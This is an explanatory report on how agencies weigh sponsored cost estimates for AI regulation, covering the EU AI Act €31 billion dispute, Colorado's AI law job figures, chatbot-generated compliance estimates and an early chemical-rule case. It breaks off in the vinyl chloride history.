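# Industry-funded economic impact estimates in AI rulemaking: how agencies should weigh them, and how they have

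## What a sponsored estimate is and how it reaches an agency

A sponsored estimate is a figure for the costs or benefits of a government rule, paid for by someone with a stake in the outcome. For example, a trade association may hire economists to estimate what a proposed rule would cost its members, or a campaign group that supports the rule may commission a study of the harm it would prevent. Both send their figures to the agency writing the rule, which has to decide how much to trust them.

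Sponsored estimates are much older than AI regulation. In 1979 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a study of the cost of federal regulation. The economist Marvin Kosters observed in *Counting the Costs* that Washington had built up its regulatory programs with little appreciation of what they might cost in total. Agencies now receive estimates about AI in much the same way, on proposals such as limits on software that screens job applicants, and officials follow a fixed procedure in handling them.

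### How an agency makes a rule

Dudley (2021) points out in *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process* that specialist agencies develop most of the detail of policy, though people who want to influence it often concentrate on Congress. A statute typically sets a goal and authorizes an agency to write rules that serve it. Those rules are as binding as the statute.

*An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the usual US rulemaking process, which comes mostly from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency first publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites the law that authorizes the rule. Anyone interested may then send comments, and sponsored estimates usually arrive as attachments to them. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days for comments. Harvard's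 Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP, 2025) notes that the Act sets no minimum and that a standing executive order recommends 60 days or more.

After the deadline, the agency reads the submissions and may change the proposal. It then publishes the final rule with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its replies to the comments. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, with some exceptions. Someone harmed by the rule can sue, and a court may strike it down on several grounds, including that the agency acted arbitrarily, which in practice means without adequate reasons. The proposal, the comments and studies, and the agency's replies make up the consultation record.

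The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office, reviews significant federal rules before agencies propose them and again before they issue the final version. It checks the rules against the President's policy and looks at the quality of the economic analysis. It generally finishes each review within 90 days.

According to the Federal Register's guidance to commenters (2014), an agency does more than count how many people support or oppose a proposal, and it must respond to substantive comments. One detailed cost study can therefore matter more than ten thousand form letters, which is a large part of why associations pay for such studies.

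Public comment is only the most visible way for a sponsored estimate to reach an agency. In Dudley's diagram of the rulemaking process, it is the fourth of eight stages, after the authorizing law, the drafting and a first round of review inside government. A company that shows its figures to officials while they are still drafting may shape the proposal. If a study arrives on the last day of a 60-day comment period, rival groups cannot answer it in the same round unless the agency reopens the file.

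Legislatures have none of these duties. Their members need not invite comments on a bill or reply in writing to a study, and they can quote a cost figure in debate without checking how it was calculated. Courts that review a statute ordinarily ask whether it is constitutional and don't assess the quality of the evidence behind it. The difference matters for AI because sponsors aim many of their estimates at both legislatures and agencies. A study that an association commissions against a bill can be submitted a year later as a comment on the rule that implements the resulting law, and only the agency has to explain how it treated the estimate. The European Union combines the two approaches, since the European Commission consults and publishes an impact assessment before it sends a bill to the Parliament and the Council.

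### What a cost-benefit analysis counts

An impact assessment is the agency's own published analysis of a proposed rule's costs and benefits. For federal rules with the largest economic effects, the agency must do a cost-benefit analysis and find that the benefits justify the costs. The arithmetic is simple, and most disputes are over the inputs.

The first ingredient is the baseline, which is what would happen, and what firms would spend, without the rule. Only changes from that baseline count as effects of the rule. If a bank already tests its lending software every year because its own auditors insist, a rule requiring the same test would cost it very little.

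Compliance cost is what firms spend on staff time, outside services and equipment to meet a rule. Some of this spending happens once, such as rewriting a program or drafting a policy, and some recurs yearly, such as an annual audit. To add the two together, an analyst has to discount future spending, because a dollar today can earn interest and is therefore worth more than a dollar due next year. At a discount rate *r*, a cost of *C* due in *t* years has a present value of *C* / (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, and a cost of *C* that recurs every year forever has a present value of *C* / *r*.

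OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* compares a rule that costs $200 million every year, indefinitely, with a measure that saves $200 million once by delaying a reporting duty for a year. The two appear to cancel out in the first year. At a 7 percent discount rate, though, the permanent cost has a present value of $2.9 billion, while the single saving is equivalent to $14 million a year. OIRA uses only the 7 percent rate here for simplicity. Circular A-4, the government's manual for impact assessments, requires agencies to show results at both 3 and 7 percent in ordinary assessments. A 2025 White House order revoked the manual's 2023 edition and restored the 2003 one.

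A transfer moves money from one party to another without using anything up. A firm that pays a licence fee is poorer by exactly what the treasury gains, so society's total cost does not change. By contrast, the hours an engineer spends on an audit are a real cost, because the engineer could have done something else with them. Some rules consist almost entirely of transfers. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) excerpts an essay by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that the analysis OIRA demands gives no useful guidance on a large part of tax and transfer rulemaking.

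Suppose a state proposes a rule for 1,000 firms that use hiring software. Each firm would have to document the software once, at a cost of $50,000, buy an outside audit every year for $20,000, and pay the state a $2,000 annual fee. Over five years each firm would spend $160,000, and a press release could truthfully put the total for all 1,000 firms at $160 million.

The fee is a transfer, so subtracting its $10 million leaves a cost of $150 million. (The state's own staff costs for running the scheme belong in the analysis as a separate line.) Suppose 400 of the firms already have the documents and buy the same audit because their customers want it. Their spending is part of the baseline, so the cost caused by the rule falls to the $90 million spent by the other 600 firms. If those 600 pay for the documents now and for the audits at the end of each year, the present value is about $79 million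 at a 7 percent discount rate and about $85 million at 3 percent.

| Step | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| All payments by all 1,000 firms | $160 million |
| Without the fee, a transfer | $150 million |
| Without the 400 firms that already comply | $90 million |
| Discounted at 7 percent | $79 million |

An analyst can reach the highest of the four figures rather than the lowest without inventing anything. None of the four includes the benefits, such as those to applicants whom faulty software would otherwise have turned away.

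Cost figures currently carry extra weight in US federal rulemaking. Under Executive Order 14192, an agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, unless the law forbids it. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), also covers a companion requirement that the combined incremental cost be "significantly less than zero". This accounting includes costs and cost savings but not benefits to the public. A high estimate for a new rule therefore increases the savings the government must find elsewhere, and a high estimate for an old rule makes its repeal look more valuable. The order does not apply to state agencies, which have written some of the most closely contested AI rules.

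### Who pays for the studies

In the most familiar arrangement, a trade association pays a consultancy to produce the estimate under the consultancy's name, and the association's members often supply the raw data by answering a survey. Some associations publish figures under their own name instead. For example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) estimates the yearly cost of a tariff that would make AI data centers more expensive to build. The paper concerns a tariff rather than an AI rule, but it is typical in putting a single round number in the headline and in coming from those who would bear part of the cost.

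Companies also have economists on staff, whose interest is obvious. These economists can use internal data that outsiders haven't seen, which makes their work better informed than outside work but harder to check. Think tanks with corporate donors are more difficult to classify. A donor may have funded the institution's general operations rather than the study itself, so the link between the money and the estimate is looser, and readers may never learn of it.

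Advocacy groups commission studies too. Ruth Ruttenberg and Associates, a consultancy, wrote *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) for the foundation of Public Citizen, a consumer group. Ruttenberg argues that agencies overestimate what protective rules will cost, in part because regulated industries often give them poor information. The foundation had as clear an interest in that conclusion as manufacturers had in the opposite one. A charitable foundation that favours regulation and pays for research on the harms of AI has the same kind of interest in the findings.

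The government can also pay for an estimate. In 2010 the economists Nicole and Mark Crain reported to the Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within government and is part of the Small Business Administration, that federal regulation had cost $1.75 trillion in 2008. They attributed $1.236 trillion of that to "economic" regulation and $281 billion to environmental rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* treats the study as an example of how hard such totals are to measure. By then, members of Congress and others had cited similar totals in support of bills to rein in the agencies.

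An agency that hires a contractor to estimate the cost of its own proposal also has a stake, since it has already said publicly that it wants the rule. It can produce a convenient figure without a contractor, too. In *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026), the environmental law scholar Farber calls the huge savings that the US Environmental Protection Agency claims from repealing major rules a "house of cards". In that case, the agency had an interest in making the old rules look expensive.

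### What firms know and agencies do not

Agencies cannot estimate many costs without information from interested parties. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) explains that the best source on what a fix would cost, or whether it is technically feasible, is often the firm the agency means to regulate. It gives the example of a regulator considering mandatory air bags. The regulator needs to know how many injuries air bags prevent, but also how much they would add to the price of a car, because a higher price could deter people from buying new, safer models. Carmakers know the most about their own costs.

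The gap between what companies and agencies know is, if anything, wider with AI. A company can look up how many hours it takes to document a model that it bought from a supplier and then adjusted, or how many of the model's decisions a person already reviews. An official has to guess at these figures from salary tables and interviews.

Regulated firms lose money if the rule is strict. Coglianese and colleagues describe a strategic game in which firms readily share information that favours them and hold back the rest. They cite the legal scholar Barton Thompson's remark that regulated businesses have an incentive to overstate costs. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson point out in the working-paper version of *Securing Truth for Power* that a firm cannot take back what it has disclosed, and that the agency can use it to regulate the whole sector. So a company that can comply cheaply has a reason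 to keep quiet about it, and the consultation record can end up full of accurate figures from firms that find compliance expensive.

Lawyers and lobbyists do not find this scandalous. In a 1982 handbook for policy advocates, DeLong describes their job as "not necessarily to seek truth" but to argue as well as they can for a particular interest. Many economists hired by one side are more scrupulous than that, but the client still chose the question and could have withheld the answer.

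There is also a case for welcoming sponsored studies, even suspect ones. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that industry pays to produce information the public can use because it hopes to influence the rule. Agencies that close themselves off from influence come closer to the public's own view but lose some of that information. Tai's point applies equally to campaign groups, which would be unlikely to pay for a study of harms that no official was going to read.

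An agency needs the figures in sponsored estimates, but they come from people who gain if it believes them, so it has to decide how much weight to give them. It could exclude sponsored estimates and rely on its own staff and on disinterested researchers. It could discount them, admitting them but marking them down for the expected slant. It could judge them on merit, looking at the data and the method and ignoring who paid. Or it could replicate them by obtaining the data and the model and running the calculation again.

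## How the estimates are built and where they go wrong

To judge a cost study on its merits or rerun its calculation, an official has to know how the analyst got the number. Analysts mostly use one of two methods. In the bottom-up method, they estimate what it costs to bring one firm or AI system into compliance with the rule and multiply by the number affected. In the top-down method, they assume that the rule raises costs or cuts investment by some percentage and feed that percentage into a computer model of the whole economy, which converts it into lost jobs and output. Surveys of firms can supply numbers for either method.

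### Multiplying up from one system

The bottom-up method fits on one line:

total cost = *N* × *s* × (*F* + *T* × *R*) × *m*

*N* is the number of AI systems (or firms) in the market, and *s* is the share of them that the rule covers. *F* is the one-time cost per system (or firm), *R* is the yearly cost, and *T* is the number of years. *m* accounts for the baseline, as the share of the work that firms are not already doing.

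Suppose a market has 10,000 AI systems and a rule covers 20 percent of them. Each covered system costs €30,000 to bring into compliance and €10,000 a year to keep compliant for five years, and firms already do 30 percent of this work. The rule then adds €112 million in costs. If it turns out to cover 40 percent of systems, the total doubles to €224 million. With coverage at 20 percent, an analyst who ignores the work firms already do gets €160 million, and one who counts the one-time cost every year gets €280 million. Combining the wider coverage with both errors gives €800 million, about seven times the original estimate.

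*N* is also a source of error, because it often comes from a forecast, and small differences in a growth rate compound over several years. Even California's official analysis of its rules on automated decisions contained a growth-rate error. For AI rules, though, the most disputed terms are *s* and *m*.

### The €31 billion dispute

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Three months later, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. Benjamin Mueller wrote the paper for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Tech Monitor describes as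 a pro-industry US think tank.

Mueller's inputs came from a study that the Commission itself had paid for. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried it out with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) based their estimate on an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. For each of the Act's five main requirements (on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy), they listed the tasks involved and estimated how long each would take, using standard tables from Germany's statistical office. The total was about 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Outside data, security testing and a fifth of a staff member's time added €18,300. This brought the yearly cost per system to €29,277, about 17 percent of its development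 cost.

Renda and colleagues estimated the number of AI systems from a market forecast rather than a count. They assumed that the EU accounts for 22 percent of world AI spending and divided that spending by €170,000 per system. On the faster of their two forecasts, EU spending reaches €66 billion in 2025, which gives about 390,000 systems and a compliance cost of €11.4 billion for that year. The yearly costs for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion, which is almost certainly the source of Mueller's headline.

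CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) raised two main objections. The 17 percent applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10 percent of the total, and it applies in full only to companies that do none of the required work already. The study included tables with both corrections. The totals below are sums of its yearly EU figures under the faster forecast, and the 35 percent rows scale them to a high-risk share that Mueller himself defended.

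| Share of AI spending covered | Work firms already do | Cost, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Mueller's headline) | Not deducted | €31.3 billion |
| 100% | Deducted | €24.2 billion |
| 35% (Mueller's estimate of exposure) | Not deducted | €11.0 billion |
| 35% | Deducted | €8.5 billion |
| 10% (CEPS) | Not deducted | €3.1 billion |
| 10% (CEPS) | Deducted | €2.4 billion |

The total depends mostly on coverage. Deducting the baseline lowers it by less than a quarter, while reducing coverage from 100 to 10 percent lowers it by 90 percent.

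Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent was arbitrary. He estimated that the sectors on the high-risk list make up as much as 35 percent of the European economy, and said regulators could lengthen the list later. Renda and colleagues did write that nobody knew the actual proportion. But the 35 percent is a worse estimate because, as CEPS pointed out, the Act regulates particular uses within a sector. In education, it covers software that grades students or decides who gets a place, but not a school's other software. Even at 35 percent, Mueller's own method gives €11 billion, and nothing in his reply justifies the original €31 billion.

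A Commission official and Mueller also disagreed about the baseline. The official said that companies have to make their products accurate and robust anyway if they want to sell them. Mueller answered that this would undermine the need for the law, and the official replied that safety and fundamental rights can't depend on companies' good will. Both can be right if some companies test carefully and others don't, because the rule's costs and benefits then both come from the careless ones. An analyst can't assume that most firms already comply when adding up the costs and that most don't when adding up the benefits.

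The Commission's study also has weaknesses, several of which make the costs look too low. It assumes a wage of €32 an hour, which most of the experts at one of its workshops thought was too low for AI specialists. Doubling that wage raises the cost per system by about 80 percent. Renda and colleagues left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants. They also estimated the number of systems in use each year from that year's spending alone. If that spending mostly buys new systems, the estimate misses older ones whose owners are still paying for oversight. Their deduction for existing practice depends on an assumed ceiling of 50 percent and an assumed schedule for other industries to catch up with the IT industry. Their €2.4 billion estimate would rise to €4.4 billion with certification, which they costed separately, or fall to €1.0 billion under their slower market forecast.

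Timing affects both sides' estimates equally. In March 2026 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE was still asking the EU to postpone the date on which the Act's requirements would apply, so the high-risk duties did not bind anyone in the five years that the €31 billion covers. The estimates make sense only as guesses about the first five years of a law in force.

The European Commission also published its own, separate impact assessment, and its summary put the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson explain that the Commission took most of its numbers from the CEPS study but chose to omit some cost categories. They warn readers not to confuse the two documents, and say that the Center for Data Innovation, which they call a lobbyist, apparently missed this distinction, among other things. An agency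 that omits cost categories its contractor included should also explain why.

### The €400,000 small firm

Mueller's other headline claim was that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk product. Most of that would go on a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company designs, checks and corrects its products. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of this system largely from interviews with one specialist in health software at Philips. They estimated that a company of 100 people with no such system would pay €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year, made up of €193,000 to €330,050 to set up the system and certify one product, plus €71,400 for upkeep. For a company of 50 people, the range is €216,000 to €319,000.

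Mueller took the top of the range for a 100-person company and applied it to businesses with up to 50 staff. CEPS objected that he had probably added two of its numbers together, but this is a weak objection because Renda and colleagues print the same sum. CEPS's other points are better. The cost falls once a company has set up the system, because a second product needs only its own documents and review, at €13,000 to €37,500. The duty applies to companies that supply high-risk AI. But the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, applied the €400,000 cost to a typical small or mid-sized firm that "deploys" such AI, which may well have bought it from someone else.

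Estimates differ on whether to include the cost of a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* reports that Commission staff said they left it out because most companies making AI already have one, and that including it would be misleading. Mueller counted it in full. The CEPS study supports neither approach. Its experts said that most established medical device companies have a quality system, but that many software-only companies were having to certify one for the first time under the EU's medical device rules. A 50-person company that already has a system would still pay €159,000 to €202,000 in the first year to upgrade and maintain it and bring one product to market. The right approach is to weight the costs for suppliers with and without a system by each group's share of suppliers, but no one in the dispute had measured those shares.

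Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, converted the €400,000 into a share of profits. An average European small or medium-sized company, Voss wrote, has a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 percent, so its profits would fall by 40 percent. That can only be true in the first year, because the €71,400 for upkeep would take about 7 percent of profits after that. The €10 million is also doubtful, since Tech Monitor gives it as the upper limit of what Mueller counted as a small business.

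Some of the original figures were still being repeated after they had been corrected. The World Economic Forum (2022) repeated the 17 percent overhead the year after CEPS had explained what was wrong with it. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) still had the old total in its headline, and repeated the 40 percent of profits and the 20 percent fall in investment. Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads DIGITALEUROPE, put the initial cost for a company of 50 people at €320,000 to €600,000. The lower number is the top of CEPS's range for a company of that size. The higher one matches the sum of three items from a German industry study, one of which, €300,000, is an annual operating cost. The article also puts the Act's cost at €3.3 billion a year, which would take more than nine years to reach the €31 billion in the headline.

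### Percentages of what?

A cost can look large or small depending on what the analyst divides it by or scales it to. A study summarised by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform estimated the AI Act's cost to a hypothetical small company in several ways. Making cost proportional to the market value of the company's AI, as in the CEPS formula, gave about €4 million, while pricing the development and compliance work directly gave €301,200. The proportional method treats one €17 million system as if it were a hundred €170,000 systems, each with its own paperwork.

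Groups that favour regulation may be tempted to understate its costs. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, estimated that complying with the European Parliament's proposed rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the capital spending needed to build such a model. It assumed San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after the model fails the first, both of which raise the estimate. But capital spending on a frontier model is so large that almost any amount of paperwork would look trivial next to it. The cost in euros would be a better measure of the burden on a smaller company.

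Estimates like these also cover only the costs to the companies that must comply. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the CEPS study for calculating only total compliance costs, which leaves out how much of the cost companies pass on to customers, whether small firms suffer more, and how the rules affect consumers' trust in AI. Some of these effects would raise the total cost and others would lower it.

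### Colorado's 40,000 jobs

In 2024, Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, a law on high-risk AI. It would require companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care to assess their systems every year, tell people that AI is involved, and let them appeal. Developers would have to document what they sell.

*Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) estimated the effects for the Common Sense Institute (CSI), a research organisation that business and community leaders founded and that calls itself a voice for free enterprise. It used a simulation from Regional Economic Models, Inc. (REMI), which starts from a forecast of the state's economy. The analyst changes one input, for example by raising the cost of production in banking, and the model calculates how much Colorado's firms lose in competitiveness, sales, investment and hiring. The estimated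 effect is the difference between the new forecast and the original. The model can show what would follow if costs rose by 1 percent, but the analyst has to find out elsewhere whether an AI law does raise them by that much.

The best-known result is a loss in 2030 of roughly 40,000 jobs and nearly $7 billion in output. Output includes sales between firms, so the loss in GDP is smaller, at just over $4 billion. Young and colleagues got these numbers by raising production costs by 1 percent in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. They give three reasons for choosing 1 percent: it is conservative, there is little data, and it shows that even a minimal burden could do serious damage. None of these is a measurement of what the law requires. The 1 percent applies to all of a sector's costs, so a hospital group that spends $1 billion a year on nurses, drugs and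 buildings would have to spend another $10 million a year because of the AI law.

The same report contains four smaller estimates that lean more on data.

| What CSI modelled | Measured | Assumed | Jobs lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer venture capital deals | 17% drop in weekly deals in Europe after its data protection law | Colorado's venture capital growth falls by the same share | 328 |
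| Smaller venture capital deals | 39.6% drop in the money raised per deal, same study | As above | 764 |
| Human resources compliance | What companies spend on HR per employee | Spending on HR technology rises by 10% | 1,480 |
| Slower growth of the tech sector | The sector's share of the state's GDP | The sector's contribution to growth falls by 40% | 30,359 |
| Higher production costs | Nothing specific to the law | Costs rise by 1% in six sectors | About 40,000 |

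The fourth row shows how a borrowed number can change its meaning. The 40 percent comes from a study by the economists Jia, Jin and Wagman of what happened to venture deals after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. It describes the average amount that a European start-up raised per deal. Young and colleagues first applied it to venture capital in Colorado, which gave 764 jobs. Then they applied the same 40 percent to the growth of the state's entire technology sector and got forty times as many. They offer no evidence that the sector's growth would shrink by the same proportion as a venture round. (There is also a slip in the summary, which gives $8.9 billion as lost personal income. In the body of the report that number is lost business sales, and lost personal income is $4.1 billion.)

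The report's own figures allow a rough check of the 40,000 jobs. In its human resources estimate, about $99 million a year in extra costs leads to 1,480 lost jobs. At that ratio, losing 40,000 jobs would take about $2.7 billion a year in extra costs. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025) reports that California's official analysts put the first-year cost of that state's automated-decision rules at $835 million, and California's economy is about seven times as big as Colorado's. The laws and industries differ, so this comparison checks only the order of magnitude, but the 1 percent looks far from conservative.

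CSI says it generally does not address effects on consumers, so its estimate leaves out the applicants whom a biased system would have rejected. Its totals for 2026 to 2036 add up each year's shortfall, so a job that is missing for eleven years counts eleven times. CSI tells readers to divide by 11 for a rough yearly figure, but someone who reads only the headline won't know to do that.

### From one state to the whole country

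In November 2025 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, extended the Colorado estimates to the whole country. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) cited CSI's 40,000-job figure and used a REMI model to estimate the effect of every state having Colorado's requirements. They wrote that small businesses' AI investment would slow by 0.17 percent, which could mean 92,000 fewer jobs. They did not explain how they got from Colorado's numbers to the 0.17 percent.

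The two job figures are inconsistent. Colorado has a little under 2 percent of the US population, so 40,000 jobs there would be equivalent to more than 2 million nationwide. Scaled by population, 92,000 jobs nationwide comes to about 1,600 in Colorado. That is close to CSI's small estimate for human resources and about a twenty-fifth of the number the Chamber quotes in the paragraph before.

Crenshaw and Richards also write that CSI projects a 1 percent decline in productivity in Colorado, and that the same decline nationally could cost up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. But the 1 percent was an assumption that CSI took from another think tank, the James Madison Institute, which had used it to calculate that AI rules would cost Florida $38 billion. Young and colleagues described the Florida result as resting solely on that assumption and applied the same assumption to Colorado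 to see what it would give.

The assumed productivity loss is large. CSI notes that published forecasts put the productivity gain from adopting AI at between 0.1 and 1.5 percent, so a law that lowered productivity by 1 percent would cancel most of the gain in the highest forecast and exceed the gain in the lowest. When productivity falls in REMI, firms need more workers to produce the same amount, so employment rises for the first few years and drops only later. An advocate who quoted an early year could use the same run to argue that AI rules create jobs.

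By June 2026 the Colorado Chamber (2026) was citing a risk of losing $5.5 billion in GDP and 30,000 jobs, "by one estimate". Those are CSI's numbers for the technology sector. The US Chamber had used CSI's numbers for companies that use AI. A reader who saw both could easily think they came from two independent studies that roughly agree.

### Asking the firms

Analysts who lack data on costs can ask companies. DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) draws on interviews with nine European start-ups and smaller firms. The association chose all nine from the nominees for its own award. Such interviews are good for finding out which requirements confuse people, but they can't support a percentage, because each company counts for about 11 percentage points and nobody knows how firms outside the association's circle would have answered.

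Respondents can also tell from the question what the asker is worried about, and a bigger sample doesn't fix that. In the US Chamber's survey, 65 percent of small businesses were concerned about the costs of conflicting state AI laws, and a third said they would scale down their use of AI if they faced rules like Colorado's or California's. Some of them might have scaled down anyway. The survey, as Crenshaw and Richards report it, has no group that answered without hearing about the laws, so there is nothing to compare that third with.

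Economists had already shown how to do better. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) surveyed more than a thousand US managers and randomly assigned them to read about a proposed general law on algorithms, their own industry regulator's plans, existing law that already applies to AI, California's privacy act, or, in the control group, none of these. All of them then made choices about adopting AI, budgets and hiring. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups show the effect of the information.

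Managers who read about the general law planned to use AI in about 16 percent fewer business processes. Industry-specific rules had a smaller effect, and the drop was larger in firms with revenue under $10 million. Lee and colleagues also found effects that an association would be unlikely to ask about in a survey. Managers who read about regulation gave more weight to safety and accidents, and in health care they planned to file more patents. Those who read about the general law moved about 3 percentage points of their AI budget into strategy, mostly from training staff and buying AI packages. The study is closer to a measurement than anything in the Colorado figures, but it recorded what managers said they would do a few minutes after reading a short text, and it dates from 2019, before generative AI reached most offices.

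Forgone innovation, meaning products that nobody launches because of a rule, is even harder to estimate. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that waiting for certification delays a company's sales and that they had not estimated the cost of the delay. Mueller's 20 percent fall in investment is one attempt to fill this gap, but it overlaps with his €31 billion cost estimate. Companies that invest less in AI build fewer systems and owe less in compliance costs, so adding the two figures in full counts some of the same money twice.

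Bonefeld-Dahl instead describes a manufacturer whose machines kept shutting down at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. That is a real cost that no compliance total would include. But one case can't show how common such decisions are, or whether another supplier went on to sell the same camera. Safety rules also exist to check products like this one, which has to detect whether a person is standing near a dangerous machine.

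### Asking language models

In March 2025, Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, used chatbots as a newer source of estimates. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at regulated companies and asked how many hours it would take to comply with each of three rules. Two were California rules, on risk assessments and automated decisions, and the third was a federal proposal to require developers of the most advanced models to report to the Commerce Department.

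| Rule | Official hours, first year | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting on advanced AI | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart concluded that officials seem to systematically underestimate the work involved, but his first-year results are mixed. Claude's and Grok's estimates were above the official figure every time, while ChatGPT's ranges started below it for both Californian rules, and its estimate for the federal rule was also lower. For later years, all three models' estimates were higher than those of the Californian officials.

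The models' answers also could not be checked against actual compliance times, since no company had yet complied. For the automated-decision rule, the answers range from 80 to 730 hours, which shows how little information the models had. The prompt's use of a compliance officer may also matter, since compliance officers have reasons to think compliance takes a long time. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check, which seems about right. The models of early 2025 were also far weaker than today's, though a better model would still need facts about companies that nobody has collected.

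His dollar totals are about ten times too high. He takes the official costs for risk assessments, $207 million at first and then $31 million to $62 million a year, and gives a ten-year present value of $4 billion to $7 billion at a 2 percent discount rate. Those inputs produce $450 million to $700 million. For the automated-decision rule he gives $18 billion to $28 billion, but his inputs produce $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion. His totals for the language models' answers are also ten times too high. The error doesn't affect the hours or the comparison between official and simulated costs.

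One of Rinehart's criticisms of the official method is valid regardless. California's analysts assumed companies would do the work in-house at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, but he found that cybersecurity consultants charge around $148. For a small firm with no compliance staff, the consultants' rate is probably more realistic.

### Warning signs

CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025) leads with a cost of "up to $97.6 billion" a year for the EU's digital rules as a whole. Of that, $2.2 billion is direct compliance, $62.5 billion is fines that regulators might impose if every case went as badly as possible, and the rest is lost revenue. Further down, the association gives a conservative figure of $38.9 billion. Its chief economist then dropped the "up to" and said the rules cost nearly $100 billion a year.

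The table lists this fault and the others described above, each with a check that an official can usually do in an afternoon if the sponsor answers questions.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope inflated | Mueller's €31 billion charges high-risk costs to all AI spending | Read the rule's definition of who is covered, then recompute with a low, middle and high share |
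| Baseline ignored | The same total assumes that no firm already tests its systems | Ask what covered firms spend now, and use the same baseline for the benefits |
| One-time costs repeated | Voss's 40 percent fall in profits is a first-year figure | Separate the first year from later ones, and count set-up once per firm rather than once per product |
| No benefits counted | Young and colleagues generally leave out consumers | Treat the result as a cost only, and look for the benefits elsewhere in the consultation record |
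| Upper bound used as headline | CCIA's $97.6 billion | Find the low and middle figures, and see how much of the total is compliance cost |
| Unpublished model | Crenshaw and Richards' 92,000 jobs | Ask for the input file and for a second run with the main input halved |
| Borrowed multiplier | A 40 percent drop in European venture deals, applied to Colorado's whole tech sector | Go back to the original study and see what it measured, where, and under which law |

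## Whether sponsored estimates err in a predictable direction: the record in chemicals

An official with no time to run these checks might mark down every sponsored estimate, but that works only if such estimates usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Researchers test this by comparing ex ante estimates, made before a rule takes effect, with ex post estimates, which measure what firms spent afterwards. AI rules are too new to offer many such pairs, but they exist for chemical and pollution rules going back to the 1970s, and they include some of the best-known wrong forecasts in regulation.

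### Vinyl chloride, 1974

Vinyl chloride is a gas that manufacturers turn into PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and cable insulation. In January 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets exposure limits for American workplaces, learned that several workers at B. F. Goodrich had died of a rare liver cancer. According to OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), the agency cut the limit from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50 in April as an emergency measure. In May it proposed allowing no detectable vinyl chloride, which in practice meant about 1 ppm.

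The Society of the Plastics Industry, the producers' trade association, replied that plants could hardly operate under such a limit. It hired the consultancy Arthur D. Little to estimate the damage. *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, a trade magazine report from August 1974, gives the estimate as a loss of 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65 billion to $90 billion in annual production.

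The consultants used an input-output model, which tracks how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate what would happen if every American PVC plant shut at once and customers found almost no substitutes within a year. Their arithmetic may have been fine, but the association had asked what the country would lose without PVC, while OSHA needed to know what it would cost to make PVC with less gas in the air.

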